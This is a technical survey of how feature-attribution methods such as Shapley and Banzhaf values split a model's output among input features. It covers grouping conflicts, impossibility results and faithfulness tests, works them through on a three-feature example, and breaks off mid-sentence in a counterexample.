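# Making feature attributions additive and conflict-free: methods and what they cost in faithfulness

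## Feature scores, additivity and three kinds of conflict

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score. Suppose a bank's model rates a loan application. An attribution divides the rating among the applicant's income, age, debts and so on, with positive scores for entries that raised it and negative scores for entries that lowered it. The parts that receive scores are called *features*. They are table columns in the bank's case, and usually words or pixels in models that process text or images.

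People who use such scores tend to add them up. They expect all the scores together to account for the rating, and the scores for three kinds of debt to add up to the score for debt. This would work for a model that simply summed its inputs, but most models worth explaining do not. In a film review, "not" matters mainly through the word that follows it, and nothing in the model determines how much of their joint effect belongs to "not". A method that makes the scores add up must still assign the joint effect somewhere. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods over the past decade. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys them and concludes that none is free of assumptions.

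### The value function and a small example

To score a feature, one compares the model's output with the feature present and with it absent. Few models accept an input with a hole in it, so analysts fill the hole with a neutral value. The neutral input as a whole is the *baseline*: a black image, say, or an average customer. Swapping features for their baseline values is *masking*. If f is the model, x the input to explain and x′ the baseline, then masking every feature outside a set S gives the *value function*

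v(S) = f(x on the features in S, x′ on all the others).

v(S) is the output to explain when S contains every feature and the baseline output when S is empty. The notation comes from game theory, where S is a coalition of players and v(S) is what they can earn together.

Take a model with three features, each either on (1) or off (0), and the output

v = 2·z1 + 4·z1·z2 + 6·z1·z2·z3.

The input to explain has all three features on, and the baseline has all three off. Eight sets of features are possible.

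| Features present | v(S) | Interaction coefficient a(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 6 |

Feature 1 is worth 2 by itself. Feature 2 does nothing without feature 1, and feature 3 does nothing without both of the others.

The last column isolates these joint effects. For a set T, the *interaction coefficient* a(T) is the part of the output that appears only when every feature in T is present. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians the Möbius coefficient. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) describes it in plain words as what a set adds on top of everything smaller than it. The formula, which *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives together with its inverse, adds and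 subtracts the values of all the subsets L of T:

a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|L|) · v(L), summed over all L ⊆ T.

For features 1 and 2 this is 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4. For all three it is 12 − 6 − 2 − 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 6. Adding the coefficients of all the non-empty subsets of S to the baseline output gives back v(S), so the coefficients lose no information. But n features have 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients, which is more than a user who asked for n scores will want to read.

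### The Shapley value

The best-known way of getting from the coefficients down to one score per feature is the *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The average of those changes is its score. As a formula, with N for the set of all n features,

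φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S ⊆ N that leave out i.

The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the example, feature 3 adds 6 if it comes last and nothing otherwise. It comes last in two of the six orders, so its score is 2. Feature 2 adds 4 in one order, 10 in two, and nothing in the three where it comes before feature 1, so its score is 24/6 = 4. Feature 1's score is 6.

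The argument for this rule uses four axioms. The scores must sum to the output minus the baseline output. Two features that are interchangeable in v must get equal scores (symmetry). A feature that never changes v must get zero (dummy). If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity). Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states this theorem with anonymity, a closely related axiom, in place of symmetry.

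The proof is short and shows where the scores come from. Consider a game that pays 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T are dummies and get zero. Those inside are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such games, with the coefficients a(T) as weights, and linearity does the rest:

φ(i) = Σ a(T) / |T|, summed over all T that contain i.

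So feature 1 gets 2 + 4/2 + 6/3 = 6, feature 2 gets 4/2 + 6/3 = 4, and feature 3 gets 6/3 = 2. This equal division comes from the symmetry axiom, since the model contains a product of three terms but doesn't specify how to divide it among the features. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) treats the equal division as a reason, separate from the axioms, to think the Shapley value is fair. The Shapley value may be fair, but the equal division is not a separate reason to think so.

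### Choices that come before the formula

The uniqueness theorem assumes a given v, but an analyst has to choose v, including its baseline. Suppose the baseline in the example had feature 2 switched on. Masking would then never change feature 2, the value function would reduce to 6·z1 + 6·z1·z3, and the Shapley values would be 9, 0 and 3 instead of 6, 4 and 2. The model, the input and the total of 12 would not change. Both lists are correct, but the original values are relative to a baseline with every feature off, and the new ones are relative to a baseline with only feature 2 on.

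*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced the DeepLIFT method, suggests choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, the paper uses an all-zero image because the background is zero. For DNA, it uses either the expected frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence. The choice is harder when there is no such background, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) acknowledges that the criteria for choosing a baseline can be unclear.

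Instead of using a fixed baseline, an analyst can represent absent features by drawing their values at random from the data and averaging the outputs (the *marginal* value function), or by averaging only over data that match the input on the features present (the *conditional* value function). The two give the same results when the features are statistically independent, but can differ greatly when they are not. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example in which a model computes y² and ignores its other input, x. In the data, x is almost always 1 and y is 1 or 2, except for one rare case in which both are 5. For that case, the conditional value function gives an expected output of 25 when only x is known, because x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5. The average output is about 2.5. Knowing x alone therefore raises the expected output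 as much as knowing y alone, and each feature gets an attribution of 11.25. With a fixed baseline, x gets zero.

Whether that is a defect depends on what the scores are meant to describe. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of fairness audits, where an auditor would take a score of 11.25 as a sign that the model uses a variable when it does not. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prefer the conditional version in *groupShapley* because it accounts for dependence between features. The concern about audits seems decisive to me for questions about the model rather than the data.

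The definition of absence also matters on real data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions on the same models, using five datasets about financial and medical risk. No definition came first on every measure. One test restores features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's confidence recovers. Average scores on this test ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 depending only on the definition.

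### Three properties that share a name

Writers on attribution use "additive" for at least three properties, and a method can have one without the others.

A single list of scores satisfies *completeness* if the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output. In the example, 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 − 0. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta.

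*Linearity* requires that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two. The example can be split into 2·z1 and the remainder. Their Shapley values are (2, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 2), which add to (6, 4, 2). Much of the game-theory literature calls this axiom "additivity", although it is about adding models rather than features.

*Group additivity* means that the score of a group of features, computed with the group as one unit, equals the sum of its members' scores. The person adding up the scores of three kinds of debt relies on this property.

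A linear attribution method is not necessarily complete. The Banzhaf value is linear and averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features with equal weight. In the example, it gives scores of 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5, which add up to 10.5, but the output is 12.

Completeness without linearity is rarer. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example that adds the model x to the model y² and uses the conditional value function. The feature y gets 22.5 from y² and nothing from x when the models are scored separately, but 13.25 when their sum is scored. The scores differ because each separate model was scored only on the feature it uses. If both features are included every time, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25, as linearity requires. The problem still matters in practice for forests of decision trees, whose trees often use different columns. Sundararajan and Najmi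 found large violations of linearity with just two shallow trees.

The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is complete and linear but lacks group additivity. Merging features 2 and 3 into a single unit gives a two-player *merged game* (game theorists call it the quotient game). The unit contributes 0 if it is added before feature 1 and 10 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 5. But the separate scores of features 2 and 3 sum to 4 + 2 = 6.

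### Three conflicts

The gap between 5 and 6 is a *grouping conflict*. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) says a conflict exists when the same input is divided in two ways and some group's score under the coarser division differs from the sum of its members' scores under the finer one. In the paper's example, one analyst scores "raining" as a whole word and another scores "rain" and "-ing" separately. In the three-feature model, the conflict comes from the term that ties features 2 and 3 jointly to feature 1. Removing a grouping conflict means changing the groups or the scoring rule until the group's score equals the sum of its members' scores. Defining the group's score as that sum also works, though Jullum and colleagues object that the sum is not generally the group's Shapley value in the merged game.

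*Opposing influences* are features that push the same neuron or output in opposite directions and partly cancel. The scores may add up correctly but hide this cancellation. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found the same pattern among pathways inside a small network trained to read handwritten digits. One neuron was highly active on images of a 3 yet contributed little to the network's score for "3". They measured all 16,384 pathways from the neuron to that score and found strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled, so weak downstream connections did not explain the small net effect. These contributions were about as large as in cases where the neuron's net effect was large. Removing this conflict can mean scoring positive and negative contributions separately or training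 a network in which less cancels, and neither approach involves groups.

*Disagreement* is a conflict between whole lists of scores, such as those that different methods produce for one model. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, on a single network that detects cyberattacks. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input, while SHAP estimates Shapley values. The rank correlation between their scores was −0.137, so a feature's rank under one tool was almost no help in predicting its rank under the other. Two other methods that shared a rule for choosing the baseline correlated above 0.9. The paper interprets this as a sign of their common set-up, not as evidence that either is correct.

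Equally accurate models can also disagree about which features matter. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares 15 pairs of classifiers on each of its datasets and finds that they reach the same decisions using different features. Removing a disagreement means settling on one list of feature scores, for instance by averaging. This is reasonable when the lists are noisy estimates of the same quantity, but if two models rely on different features, the average may describe neither model.

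### Faithful to outputs or to the computation

Every such repair raises the question of *faithfulness*, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model does. This can mean matching the model's outputs. Scores of 6, 4 and 2 for three features exactly reproduce the output when all three are present and when none is. With only features 1 and 2 present, their scores add up to 10, but the model returns 6. Completeness does not rule out such errors. Measures such as infidelity, the mean squared gap between predicted and actual changes in output, are designed to detect them.

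Conflict can also refer to the steps by which the model computes its output. Suppose a second network computes the 2·z1 in the example as 5·z1 along one pathway and −3·z1 along another. Its outputs match the first network's on all eight inputs, so v, the interaction coefficients and the Shapley values are identical, even though only the second network contains opposing influences. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with identical outputs receive identical attributions, among the axioms for attribution methods. This property is useful for explaining how the output depends on the input, but it means that no score computed from v, however accurate, can help explain how the network works.

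*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) names the two standards. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given distribution of inputs. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) place attribution methods in general on the behavioural side. They also note that an explanation that correctly reconstructs every component of a model, and how the components fit together, will produce the right outputs, but that correct outputs don't guarantee correct components.

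## Why a group's score differs from the sum of its members' scores

In the three-feature model, features 1 and 2 have Shapley values of 6 and 4. If an analyst merges them into one unit and recomputes the scores, the unit gets 9, not 10. The missing point goes to feature 3, whose score rises from 2 to 3, although the model and the input are the same.

### Where the gap comes from

The Shapley value divides each interaction coefficient a(T) equally among the members of T, and merging changes how many members there are. Let T have k members inside the group S and m outside it. Before the merger, the k features inside the group together get

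a(T) · k/(k + m).

After the merger, the group is a single member alongside the m outsiders, and it gets

a(T) · 1/(1 + m).

Merging therefore changes what the group gets from T by

a(T) · m(1 − k) / ((1 + m)(k + m)),

and the whole gap is the sum of these changes over all T that include a member of S.

The change is zero if m = 0, because the group then gets the whole coefficient either way. It is also zero if k = 1, because merging a single feature changes nothing. A conflict therefore requires an interaction between at least two features inside the group and at least one outside it. For the group {1, 2}, only the term 6·z1·z2·z3 meets this condition. With k = 2 and m = 1, it contributes 6·(−1)/(2·3) = −1, which accounts for the drop from 10 to 9. The same term lowers the score of each other pair by 1 when that pair is merged.

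Merging lowers a group's score when such an interaction is positive and raises it when the interaction is negative, sometimes by a large amount. Suppose ten words of a sentence affect the output only when all ten appear with an eleventh. The ten words get a total of 10/11 of the joint effect if they are scored separately, but only half if they are scored as one phrase.

Analysts often group all the features at once, as when they switch from pixels to image regions. If an interaction T involves features from g groups, each group gets a(T)/g, however many of its features are in T. Compared with summing the members' scores, this shifts credit from groups with many features in T to groups with few. The two totals for T are the same if each of the g groups has the same number of features in T.

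Neither 9 nor 10 is an error. Both scores come from dividing the same joint effects equally, once between two units and once among three, and the model doesn't determine how many units to use.

### Models without a conflict

If no interaction in a model involves more than two features, then none can have two features inside a group and one outside it, so merging never changes a group's total. Totals can also stay the same in models with larger interactions, because the contributions of different interactions can cancel. For example, a model of four features might return 0 when at most two are present, 1 when any three are present and 2 when all four are. Each of its three-way coefficients is 1 and its four-way coefficient is −2, but each feature scores 0.5, each merged pair scores 1 and each merged trio scores 1.5, so no group has a conflict.

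Some users want more than this. They want the members' scores to sum to what the group produces on its own, v(S) − v(∅), for every group. Applied to a group of one, this requirement fixes each score: φ(i) = v({i}) − v(∅). Applied to any larger group, it then says

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ [v({i}) − v(∅)], summed over all i in S.

That is the definition of an additive model. The argument doesn't rely on any property of the Shapley value, so no method of scoring single features can meet the requirement for a model with interactions.

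groupShapley computes Shapley values by treating each group of features as a single unit. Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores if two conditions hold: the model is a sum of functions that each use features from only one group, and the groups are statistically independent. They stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that real applications rarely meet them.

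The method needs the independence condition because it uses the conditional value function, which can contain interactions that the model lacks. Suppose a model returns feature 1 and ignores features 2 and 3, but all three are always equal in the data. The average output is 0 and the output to explain is 6. Knowing any one feature reveals the output, so v(S) = 6 for every non-empty S. Each feature scores 2, but if two of them are merged, the pair scores 3 instead of the sum of 4, even though the model uses only one feature.

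Jullum and colleagues also measured the gap in simulations with ten normally distributed features in either three or five groups. Adding products of features from different groups to a linear model did not widen the gap, which agrees with the derivation because each product involves only two features. Correlation between the features did widen it. With the correlation within groups held at 0.87, the gap stayed small as long as the correlation between groups was small. An analyst who wants few conflicts thus has some reason to group features that depend on each other.

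Jullum and colleagues also found a large gap for a model built from cosines of single features and terms of the form a·b + a·b² + b·a², with a and b from different groups, even when all features were independent. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. No term involves more than two features, so the function as written cannot have a grouping conflict when the features are independent. The gap may come from estimation error. They approximated each value by averaging 1,000 random samples, and they give this as the reason their gaps were not exactly zero even where both conditions held.

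The groupShapley paper objects that the sum of the members' scores is not a Shapley value of the game in which each group is a single player, but this only restates that the two numbers measure different things. Its other argument, that the sum is slower to compute, is stronger because with 50 features in five groups, groupShapley cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³.

A similar gap arises when scores describe a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines v(S), in one version of its method, as the fall in expected error when the analyst shuffles only the features outside S instead of all of them. It calls the difference between a group's Shapley importance and the sum of its members' importances the remainder, R. R contains only interactions of three or more features that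 cross a group boundary, because effects within the group and two-feature effects between groups cancel out.

Au and colleagues propose R as a measure of how much of this higher-order interaction a model has learned. A non-zero remainder shows that such interactions exist in v, but the four-feature example above has a remainder of zero for every group despite its three-way and four-way interactions. These interactions are also in the error, not in the model's output, and a non-linear measure of error can create interactions that the output does not have.

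### No scoring rule keeps every property

A rule other than the Shapley value might avoid the gap. Suppose a rule is complete and always gives a merged group the sum of its members' scores. Take three features, with a baseline output of zero, and merge features 2 and 3. The total and the pair's score stay the same, so feature 1's score must too. The merged game has only three values, v({1}), v({2,3}) and the full output, so feature 1's score can depend only on those.

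By the same reasoning, feature 2's score depends only on v({2}), v({1,3}) and the full output. Merging features 1 and 2 shows that their joint score depends only on v({1,2}), v({3}) and the full output. If v({1}) or v({2,3}) changes while all the other values stay fixed, neither the joint score nor feature 2's score can change, so feature 1's score cannot change either.

Feature 1's score therefore depends only on the full output, as do the scores of the other two features. This means a feature gets the same score whether the model relies on it or ignores it. If ignored features must get zero, every feature must always get zero, so the scores cannot sum to an output of 12.

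Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proved a closely related result in game theory: no rule satisfies all three of completeness, zero for null players (players who never change v) and neutrality to collusion. Two colluding players remain separate players but contribute only when both are present, as defined in van den Brink (2009), *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes*.

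Cho and Ju (2016), in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, prove the corresponding result for a collusion in which the presence of any member brings in all the others. For three players, their proof starts with a game whose value is 1 whenever two particular players are present. The axioms require each of those two players to score 1/2. It follows that in the game whose value is 1 only when all three players are present, the scores sum to 3/4, whereas completeness requires them to sum to 1.

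A group's score depends on how its features are merged. In the example, the Shapley values of features 2 and 3 sum to 6, but the pair gets 5 when treated as a single unit. It gets 6⅔ if the features count only when both are present, and 3⅓ if either one brings in the other.

### What each way out costs

The Banzhaf value gives features 2 and 3 a total of 5 under all three forms of merging, the same as the sum of their separate scores. *Collusion properties of values* (1994) proves the general result for two players who join forces, and adds that in some weighted voting games two voters who do so lower the sum of their Shapley values. However, the Banzhaf value does not guarantee completeness, and it guarantees equal totals only for pairs. If an interaction T has k members inside the group and m outside it, those k members get k·a(T)/2^(k+m−1) in total before the group is merged into one unit,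 and the unit gets a(T)/2^m afterwards. These amounts are equal only when k is 1 or 2. Merging all three features of the example raises their total from 10.5 to 12.

Another way to remove the difference is to drop the requirement that features the model ignores score zero. Van den Brink's 2009 paper notes that equal division is the only complete and symmetric rule that is neutral to collusion. Equal division gives each feature in the example a score of 4, so the scores explain nothing about the model.

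Compromises exist. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, weaken the zero rule. Suppose one adds to a game a second game in which some player is null. Their axiom allows that player's score to change, but only by an amount that depends on the second game's total. With completeness, linearity and symmetry, this permits exactly the rules

α · (equal division) + (1 − α) · (Shapley value), for any real number α.

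Setting α = 1/2 halves every conflict under van den Brink's form of collusion, but in a three-feature model with an output of 12, it also gives a score of 2 to a feature that the model ignores. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues defend weaker rules on grounds of social justice. They argue, for instance, that the strict rule, which gives nothing to those who contribute nothing, would justify denying unemployed people a share of national income. This argument doesn't apply to feature attribution, because an unused table column has no moral claim to a share of the output.

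A rule can also keep all three properties if it allows fewer mergers. Van den Brink shows that this is possible when a network without cycles links the players and only connected groups can form. Park and Ju (2016) find that, for games on a network, the properties are compatible exactly when the network is a tree, and Cho and Ju find the same condition for their kind of collusion.

Words in a sentence are a simple case because they form a line. If we add the example's features in the order 1, 2, 3 and score each by the change it causes, the scores are 2, 4 and 6. Merging features 1 and 2 gives 6, and merging features 2 and 3 gives 10, so a merged group of neighbours always scores the sum of its members' scores. But each joint effect goes entirely to whichever of its features comes last, and reversing the order gives feature 1 all 12 points. The Owen value also restricts mergers, but does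 so by fixing the groups in advance.

### Explaining the conflict instead of removing it

Zheng and colleagues object to methods that suppress the conflict, in which they include Faith-Shap, a method that fits scores by regression. "We need to face and accept such a conflict," they write, and to explain which interactions cause it. The impossibility results support accepting the conflict, but their explanation of it is less convincing.

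They decompose the output into AND effects, which require every member of a set, and OR effects, which require at least one. The example needs only AND effects, and these are the coefficients a(T). Zheng and colleagues give a group one equal share of a(T) per member, but only from interactions that contain the whole group:

score(S) = Σ a(T) · |S|/|T|, summed over all T that contain every member of S.

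They call this the shared part of the members' sum. The rest is the conflicting part:

Σ a(T) · |T ∩ S|/|T|, summed over all T that contain some members of S but not all.

On this account, a group has a conflict exactly when the model uses part of the group without the rest.

The paper, however, defines a conflict under the Shapley value as the gap between a group's merged score and the sum of its members' scores. The new group score is a different quantity from this gap, as the running example shows.

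| Group | Members' sum | Merged Shapley score | Group score of Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| {1, 3} | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| {2, 3} | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 12 | 12 | 6 |

For the group {1, 2}, the new score is 4 + 4 = 8, and the conflicting part is 2, all of it from the term 2·z1. But that term causes no conflict, because the group gets 2 from it whether or not the features are merged. The actual gap comes from 6·z1·z2·z3, which the account places entirely in the shared part, so it attributes the gap to the wrong interaction. The last row is also odd, because the group of all features produces the whole output of 12 but gets a score of 6.

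A group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores even in an additive model. For z1 + z2, the pair gets a score of 0, although its merged score and its members' sum are both 2. The 0 depends on the decomposition, because the same model also equals an AND effect of 1 plus an OR effect of 1 on the pair, which gives the group a score of 2. Zheng and colleagues choose the decomposition with the smallest total strength, but that rule doesn't settle the choice here because both decompositions have a total strength of 2.

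The paper also adopts the axiom that a group scores zero if it includes any feature the model ignores. A phrase responsible for the model's whole verdict on a film would therefore score zero if the analyst grouped it with a comma that the model ignores.

None of this makes the score useless. It measures how much of the output depends on having the whole group present, which is worth knowing when one wants to find features that a model uses together. The paper's three metrics serve that purpose. Let U = score(S)/|S| be a member's equal part of the group score, and W the rest of its Shapley value. Then

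R(i) = |U| / (|U| + |W|).

Positive and negative interactions can cancel inside U and W, so R′(i) works with absolute strengths. It divides the sum of |a(T)|/|T| over interactions that contain the whole group by the same sum over all interactions that contain feature i. Q(S) does this for the group:

Q(S) = Σ |a(T)|·|S|/|T| over T containing all of S, divided by Σ |a(T)|·|T ∩ S|/|T| over T containing any of S.

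In the running example, the group {1, 2} has R = 2/3 for feature 1, which also acts alone, and R = 1 for feature 2, which doesn't act alone. Q is 8/10.

To test the metrics, Zheng and colleagues trained neural networks on 20 functions with known interactions. Each function is a weighted sum of products of on/off features. They call a group of features purely faithful if some interactions contain all of it and none contains only part, purely unfaithful if some contain only part of it and none contains all, and partially faithful if both kinds occur.

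| Type of group | Mean R | Mean R′ | Mean Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely faithful | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Partially faithful | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Purely unfaithful | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The definitions alone would give 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row for the exact functions. The results therefore show that the networks learned the functions well and that the calculation recovers what they learned, but not that the metrics detect grouping conflicts. For example, in the model 6·z1·z2·z3, the group {1, 2} is purely faithful and gets 1 on every metric, even though its score is 3 when merged and its members' scores sum to 4.

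Zheng and colleagues also rebuilt Shapley values from their group scores plus the leftover interactions, with average errors between 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ for groups of one to five features, and rebuilt the networks' outputs with similarly small errors. Both reconstructions are algebraic identities that hold for any value function, including a table of random numbers, so the errors reflect rounding and provide no evidence about how networks work.

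The language experiments are more informative, though the main text gives only a couple of examples. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the models BERT-large and LLaMA to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, and selected ten words per sentence as features. "Mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743 in BERT-large and 0.746 in LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, had a Q of 0.425 in BERT-large, with an R of 0.145 for "rivaling" and 0.250 for "blair". In image classifiers, regions that together showed something recognisable, such as a horse's head, also scored higher than random sets of regions. These comparisons suggest that the networks combine some of the features that people would combine.

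The last application is to Go, where Zheng and colleagues analysed the network that KataGo, a strong Go program, uses to judge positions. Professional players chose ten stones on a board, five of each colour, and the analysis treated the other stones as fixed background. Candidate groups came either from shapes that players recognise or from the network's strongest interactions, and a positive group score meant that the shape favoured White. Five expert players compared the results with their own intuition, and some shapes did not match it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network may have picked up long-term patterns that humans miss, and report that the experts learned something from them. That may be so, but the comparison cannot reveal a wrong score if matches count as confirmation and mismatches count as discoveries. Playing on from positions with and without a shape would be a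 better test of whether it helps White.

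## How faithfulness is tested, and what additive scores cannot show

Completeness requires only that the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs at two inputs, the one being explained and the baseline. In the three-feature example, the Shapley values meet this requirement, but so do scores of 4, 4 and 4, or 100, −50 and −38. A method designed to satisfy completeness passes a check of the sum automatically, so the check can reveal a coding error but not a misleading explanation.

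A more demanding test uses the scores to predict the model's output when only some features are present. The output should equal the sum of those features' scores.

| Features present | Model output | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 12 |

The prediction is too high in all six rows between the first and the last. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical version of the problem. A system recommends 4 units of insulin and gives three test results weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor expects it to recommend 2 units without the third result, but it might recommend 3 and give the remaining results weights of 1.5 each.

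They also prove that no explanation simpler than the model can use the same function for every input and be exact at all of them, because a function that is exact everywhere is the model itself. Some error is therefore unavoidable, and the tests below differ mainly in which errors they count.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity for any random change to the input. If the change consists of removing a random set D of features from the full set N, infidelity is

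INFD = E[ ( Σ φ(i) − [v(N) − v(N without D)] )² ], with the sum over all i in D.

The analyst chooses how to draw D, and this choice largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove this for several choices. If D always contains every feature, any complete list has zero infidelity. If D is always a single feature, the best scores are *occlusion* scores, the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. Tiny changes to one feature at a time favour the gradient, and a particular weighting of all subsets favours the Shapley value.

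| Scores | Remove all three | Remove one at random | Remove one or two at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 29.3 | 20.7 |
| Equal division: 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 34.7 | 23.3 |
| Occlusion: 12, 10, 6 | 256 | 0 | 28.7 |

In the last column, the six possible sets are equally likely, and no complete list of scores has a lower error than the Shapley values. The incomplete list 8.4, 6.4 and 4.4, which sums to 19.2, reduces the error to 6.3, so most of the Shapley values' error on this test comes from requiring completeness.

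Yeh and colleagues treat the framework's ability to reproduce existing methods as a point in its favour. That ability also means that low infidelity is weak evidence for a method designed to minimise error under the same perturbations. They also propose new perturbations, such as removing square patches of an image, because most of what scattered missing pixels contained can be inferred from the surrounding pixels.

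### The share of variance that scores reproduce

Another test draws many random masks, each keeping or removing every feature with equal probability, and asks how much of the variation in the model's output the scores reproduce. If v̂(S) is the predicted output and v̄ the average output over all masks, then

R² = 1 − Σ [v̂(S) − v(S)]² / Σ [v(S) − v̄]².

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) estimates R² from 10,000 random masks per input.

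The sums of Shapley values in the first table have an R² of only 0.03. They rank the partial inputs roughly correctly, but the predictions are too high. Subtracting 3.25 from every prediction raises R² to 0.69, close to 0.70, the maximum for any additive list in this example. The Banzhaf values reach that maximum if the constant can also be chosen freely. But the shifted predictions are no longer exact at the baseline or the full input.

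R² values from different papers may not be comparable, because the formula for R² varies. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) divides the squared error by Σ v(S)² instead of the variation around the average. With that formula, the same unshifted Shapley predictions would score 0.34.

Most random masks also damage the input heavily. For a text of 100 words, about 95% of them remove between 40 and 60 words. Testing on such masks suits methods that fit a function to them, especially if the function includes interactions. On long texts, Kang and colleagues found that their interaction model reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20% better than scores for single features did. An additive function cannot represent joint effects, however much data it is fitted to. In *ProxySPEX* (2025), a linear fit stopped improving as the number of training masks grew,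 while an interaction model continued to improve.

### Removing features in order of importance

Deletion and insertion curves use only the ranking of the features. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced them for image classifiers. Deletion removes pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest, records the probability of the predicted class after each step, and takes the area under the curve. A small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, and a large area is good.

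In the running example, deleting features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives outputs of 12, 0, 0 and 0, while the reverse order gives 12, 6, 2 and 0. Shapley, Banzhaf and occlusion scores all rank the features 1, 2, 3, so they produce the same curve, as would scores of 100, 1 and 0. These tests can help someone decide which pixels to look at first, but they provide no evidence that the scores for three kinds of debt can be added up.

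The curves tend to favour methods that work by masking. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduces one such method and reports that it beat all the other methods tested on insertion. The paper describes this result as expected, because the method makes its maps by perturbing the input in much the same way as the test does.

*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020 for language models, examine a selected set R, often the k highest-scoring features:

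comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without R)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R).

A good R has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model's prediction depended on R, and low sufficiency, meaning R alone is nearly enough for that prediction.

In the example, feature 1 alone has a comprehensiveness of 12, and adding feature 2 to the set leaves it at 12 because removing feature 1 already destroys all the joint effects. The addition does improve sufficiency, from 10 to 6. When either of two words is enough to make a film review positive, removing one changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is zero, but keeping only that word gives a perfect sufficiency of zero. Methods therefore score well on comprehensiveness if they find one indispensable member of each joint effect, and on sufficiency if they find a complete working set.

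Even the scale of the output can affect the result of a faithfulness test. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares attribution methods on language models that make quick decisions. LIME led slightly on comprehensiveness measured in probabilities, but the difference was not significant in log-odds.

### Three criteria, three winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, November 2026) proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings. Its counterexample is a model with four on/off features that outputs 20 when all are on and 0 when at most one is. Turning off only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The relevant outputs with only two features on are v({1,2}) = 1, v({1,4}) = 5, v({3,4}) = 6 and v({2,3})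 = 7.

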